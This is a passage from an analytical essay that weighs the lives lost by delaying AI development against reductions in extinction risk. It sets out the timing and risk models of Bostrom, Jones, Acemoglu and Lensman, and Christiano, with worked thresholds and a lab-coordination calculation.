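That is about 1 in 1,400. This holds even if AI doesn't save all 6 million in its first year. If the benefits take 20 years to build up, starting a year later delays every stage by a year, and the total loss is still 6 million.

The threshold moves in proportion to the benefit:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
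|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |

Whether a 0.07-point reduction is large depends on how large the danger is to begin with. Over half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, removing a hundredth of the danger is more than enough to justify a year's delay. At 1 percent, the delay has to remove about 7 percent of the danger, and at 0.1 percent, nearly three-quarters. Below 0.07 percent, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes all of the danger.

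Pinker would be right to reject a year's delay if doom is as improbable as he thinks, but he would have to be very confident of that. Someone who put the risk at only 1 percent, and expected a year of work to reduce it by a tenth, should still accept the delay.

Counting lives gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5, and most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each person it saved another ten years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would fall to about 0.02 points.

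Slow clinical trials may reduce the harm from delay less than Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies. If scientists have to discover a drug before they can test it, discovering it a year later also means finishing the trials a year later. The delay matters less if trial sites already have more promising drugs than they can test, because a new drug would have to wait anyway.

If Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model postponed all the benefits of AI by six weeks, it would lead to about 700,000 deaths on the same assumptions. To make up for them, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. Lifland thinks the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If that is right, and the benefits slip by about the same amount, far fewer lives would be lost, but there would also be much less extra time before those capabilities arrive.

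### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes a far larger benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually do so.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 percent in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

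(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which gives *x* < 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would drop to 33 percent. The formula only calculates when the average number of remaining years goes up. It leaves out the option of waiting until the operation is safer, and Bostrom doesn't recommend going ahead at a 97 percent risk.

His next model includes that option. Each year of waiting makes superintelligence safer, but some people die before it arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many combinations of danger and safety progress, including these:

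| Chance of disaster if launched now | Danger shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay makes sense when the danger is high and safety research is making slow but real progress. If the research is nearly useless, there is little reason to wait for it, and if it is very fast, the wait is short.

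These waits are too short because the model overestimates how many people die during them. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. The real rate is about 0.7 percent, because most people alive today are far from old age. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using realistic death rates lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years.

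Bostrom also favors building the system quickly and then pausing before it is fully deployed. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow down as the easy discoveries run out. In one scenario, the danger falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for another year, and 5 percent after that. If the danger starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, long enough to cover the first two periods.

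This is a reason not to slow down too early, and it resembles Amodei's argument that researchers needed capable models before they had much to study. But a lab can wait and pause at a later stage only if it still has a lead. AI may also reach that stage gradually, while its developers are already using it to build the next model, so there may be no obvious moment to stop.

A fixed launch date is a poor plan. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they don't. This policy only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

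People would also choose different launch dates. A 90-year-old or someone with terminal cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner, because the old and sick can't wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström strongly disagrees with Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and criticizes an essay by Amodei on the same grounds, though Amodei has since called for pacing. Bostrom limits the paper to the interests of people who are already alive, and says that other factors matter too. But many people alive today care about more than how long they themselves can expect to live. A grandmother might refuse a gamble that raised her life expectancy if it put her grandchildren at risk.

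### How much danger economic growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks the question about wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can switch on a powerful AI for *T* years and then switch it off. While it is on, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. The expected benefit is the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of living at the final level of consumption, *c*:

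expected benefit = e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*)

Here *c*₀ is consumption today, and *u* turns consumption into wellbeing. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* but puts everything at risk with probability δ. The best time to stop is when the two balance:

*v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ δ

The term *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is about 6 today in Jones's calculation, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. With growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent annual risk, *g* ÷ δ is 10, so society should keep the AI on until *v* reaches 10.

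How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists call risk aversion and measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years with AI on | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
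| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The first row surprised Jones, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In it, people with fairly ordinary preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to become about 50 times richer. But if the annual risk doubles to 2 percent, *g* ÷ δ falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so nobody in the table would switch the AI on.

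With γ at 2, unlimited consumption would make life only one-sixth better than it is now. Someone with these preferences wouldn't accept a risk above 1 in 7, however much growth a techno-optimist promised.

In a second version of Jones's model, AI lengthens lives by reducing deaths from other causes. People then tolerate far more risk, even with a high γ, because they are trading life for life. A healthy year at 90 may be worth as much as one at 40, whereas extra goods lose value as people acquire more of them. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a person who cared only about the average number of years they had left would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

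The case for hurrying therefore depends more on medical benefits than on economic ones, and medicine is also where institutions are likely to slow AI down most.

Amodei has compared the effect of caution to an economy growing 9 percent a year instead of 10, with the lost percentage point as a kind of insurance premium. After ten years, the economy would be 2.37 times its original size instead of 2.59. The premium over that decade is therefore a delay of about one year, which is how much longer the slower economy takes to reach 2.59 times its original size.

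Jones's model gives a simple test of whether the premium is worth paying. When γ is 1, the expected benefit at the best stopping time depends only on the ratio of *g* to δ. Cutting growth from 10 to 9 percent is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to less than 0.9 percent. (The model compares only where people end up, so it ignores the extra time they spend getting there.)

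In the 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones starts from what governments already pay to save lives. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, without counting future generations. This conclusion depends on the spending reducing the risk, which is much harder to establish than the value of a life.

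### Adopting slowly while learning

Bostrom and Jones both treat AI as something everyone adopts at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, lets each part of the economy adopt it at a different time. Nobody in the model knows at first whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some of the industries using it by then won't be able to go back to the old technology.

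Time without a disaster is evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20 percent chance of revealing itself each year (invented numbers). After five quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous is:

0.5 × 0.8⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 25 percent

After ten quiet years it is about 10 percent. The best policy is to begin with a few industries and speed up as confidence grows. Companies left alone adopt too early because other people bear part of any damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows along with its benefits. This contradicts the usual argument that a more promising technology should be adopted sooner.

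Their model supports staged releases, and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to a few cyber defenders first is a rough example. The model is much less informative about slowing research, since a company can adopt an existing AI model slowly while a lab trains the next one.

The critics can also reply that, in the main version of the model, evidence accumulates over time even if hardly anyone has adopted the technology. In practice, people learn a lot by using it, so ten years without an accident are weak evidence of safety if it was hardly used. Ideally, early adoption would happen where there is much to learn and little risk of irreversible harm, for example in customer service before power grids.

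### If future generations count

The calculation so far counts only the 8.2 billion people whom extinction would kill, not those who might have been born later. If another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, roughly as many as have ever lived, a year's delay would break even by reducing extinction risk by about 0.006 percentage points, or 1 in 18,000, instead of 0.07.

Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the huge collection of galaxies that includes our own, each second of delay would lose around 100 trillion potential lives, even on his lower estimate. At first, this seems to mean that anyone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible should hurry.

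But he concluded that such a person should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving late loses a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1 percentage point better chance of reaching it is worth:

0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years of delay

The two Bostrom papers therefore reach very different conclusions without contradicting each other. The 2003 paper counts everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 paper counts only people alive now, for whom a delay of ten million years would be useless. No experiment on AI can settle which group to count. Many people give future generations some weight but don't think that failing to create a happy person is as bad as letting one die.

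Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) that doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. Progress has done people enormous good, but speeding it up is less valuable in the long run than that record suggests, because growth can't continue at modern rates for thousands of years without running into physical limits. If civilization survives, it will probably reach roughly the same level of technology either way. Speeding everything up would bring both that level and the dangers along the way a few years closer. Whether civilization gets there safely matters far more in the long run.

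This is a strong argument about the distant future, but it doesn't help a patient who will die next year. It also assumes that a delay doesn't change civilization's long-term future. People who worry about China point out that a delay of a few years could have permanent effects if it determined which government controlled the most powerful AI.

Counting future people makes other disasters more important as well. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that safe superintelligence would remove this risk. Each year of delay then adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, so it has to reduce the risk from AI by more than that. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these dangers against each other and concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational for humanity. It also concludes that people who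 care only about their own survival should accept even more.

### When delay doesn't make AI safer

All these calculations assume that delay makes AI safer. If it doesn't, patients lose just as much and nothing makes up for it. In the basic example, a year of delay that doesn't improve safety leads to 6 million lost lives. Counting future generations doesn't justify a delay like this, because it doesn't reduce the risk to them.

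Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the military. A pause could also become a permanent ban. If a one-year pause had a 1 percent chance of lasting 50 extra years, its expected length would be 1.5 years, and the break-even point would rise from 0.07 to 0.11 percentage points.

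Rivals change the calculation more than any of these. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by 0.5 points if all the leading labs join in. If they don't, a less careful lab takes the lead and the chance rises by 0.1 points. (These numbers are invented.) In the second case the benefits of AI arrive on time, since the rival supplies them, so the 0.07 points for lost lives apply only if everyone waits. The lab should delay if:

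chance that the others join × (0.5 − 0.07) > chance that they don't × 0.1

This works out to a chance of at least about 19 percent that the others will join. A lab can avoid much of the risk by promising to wait only if its rivals do, as OpenAI proposed in November. The promise is useful only if each lab can tell whether the others are waiting.
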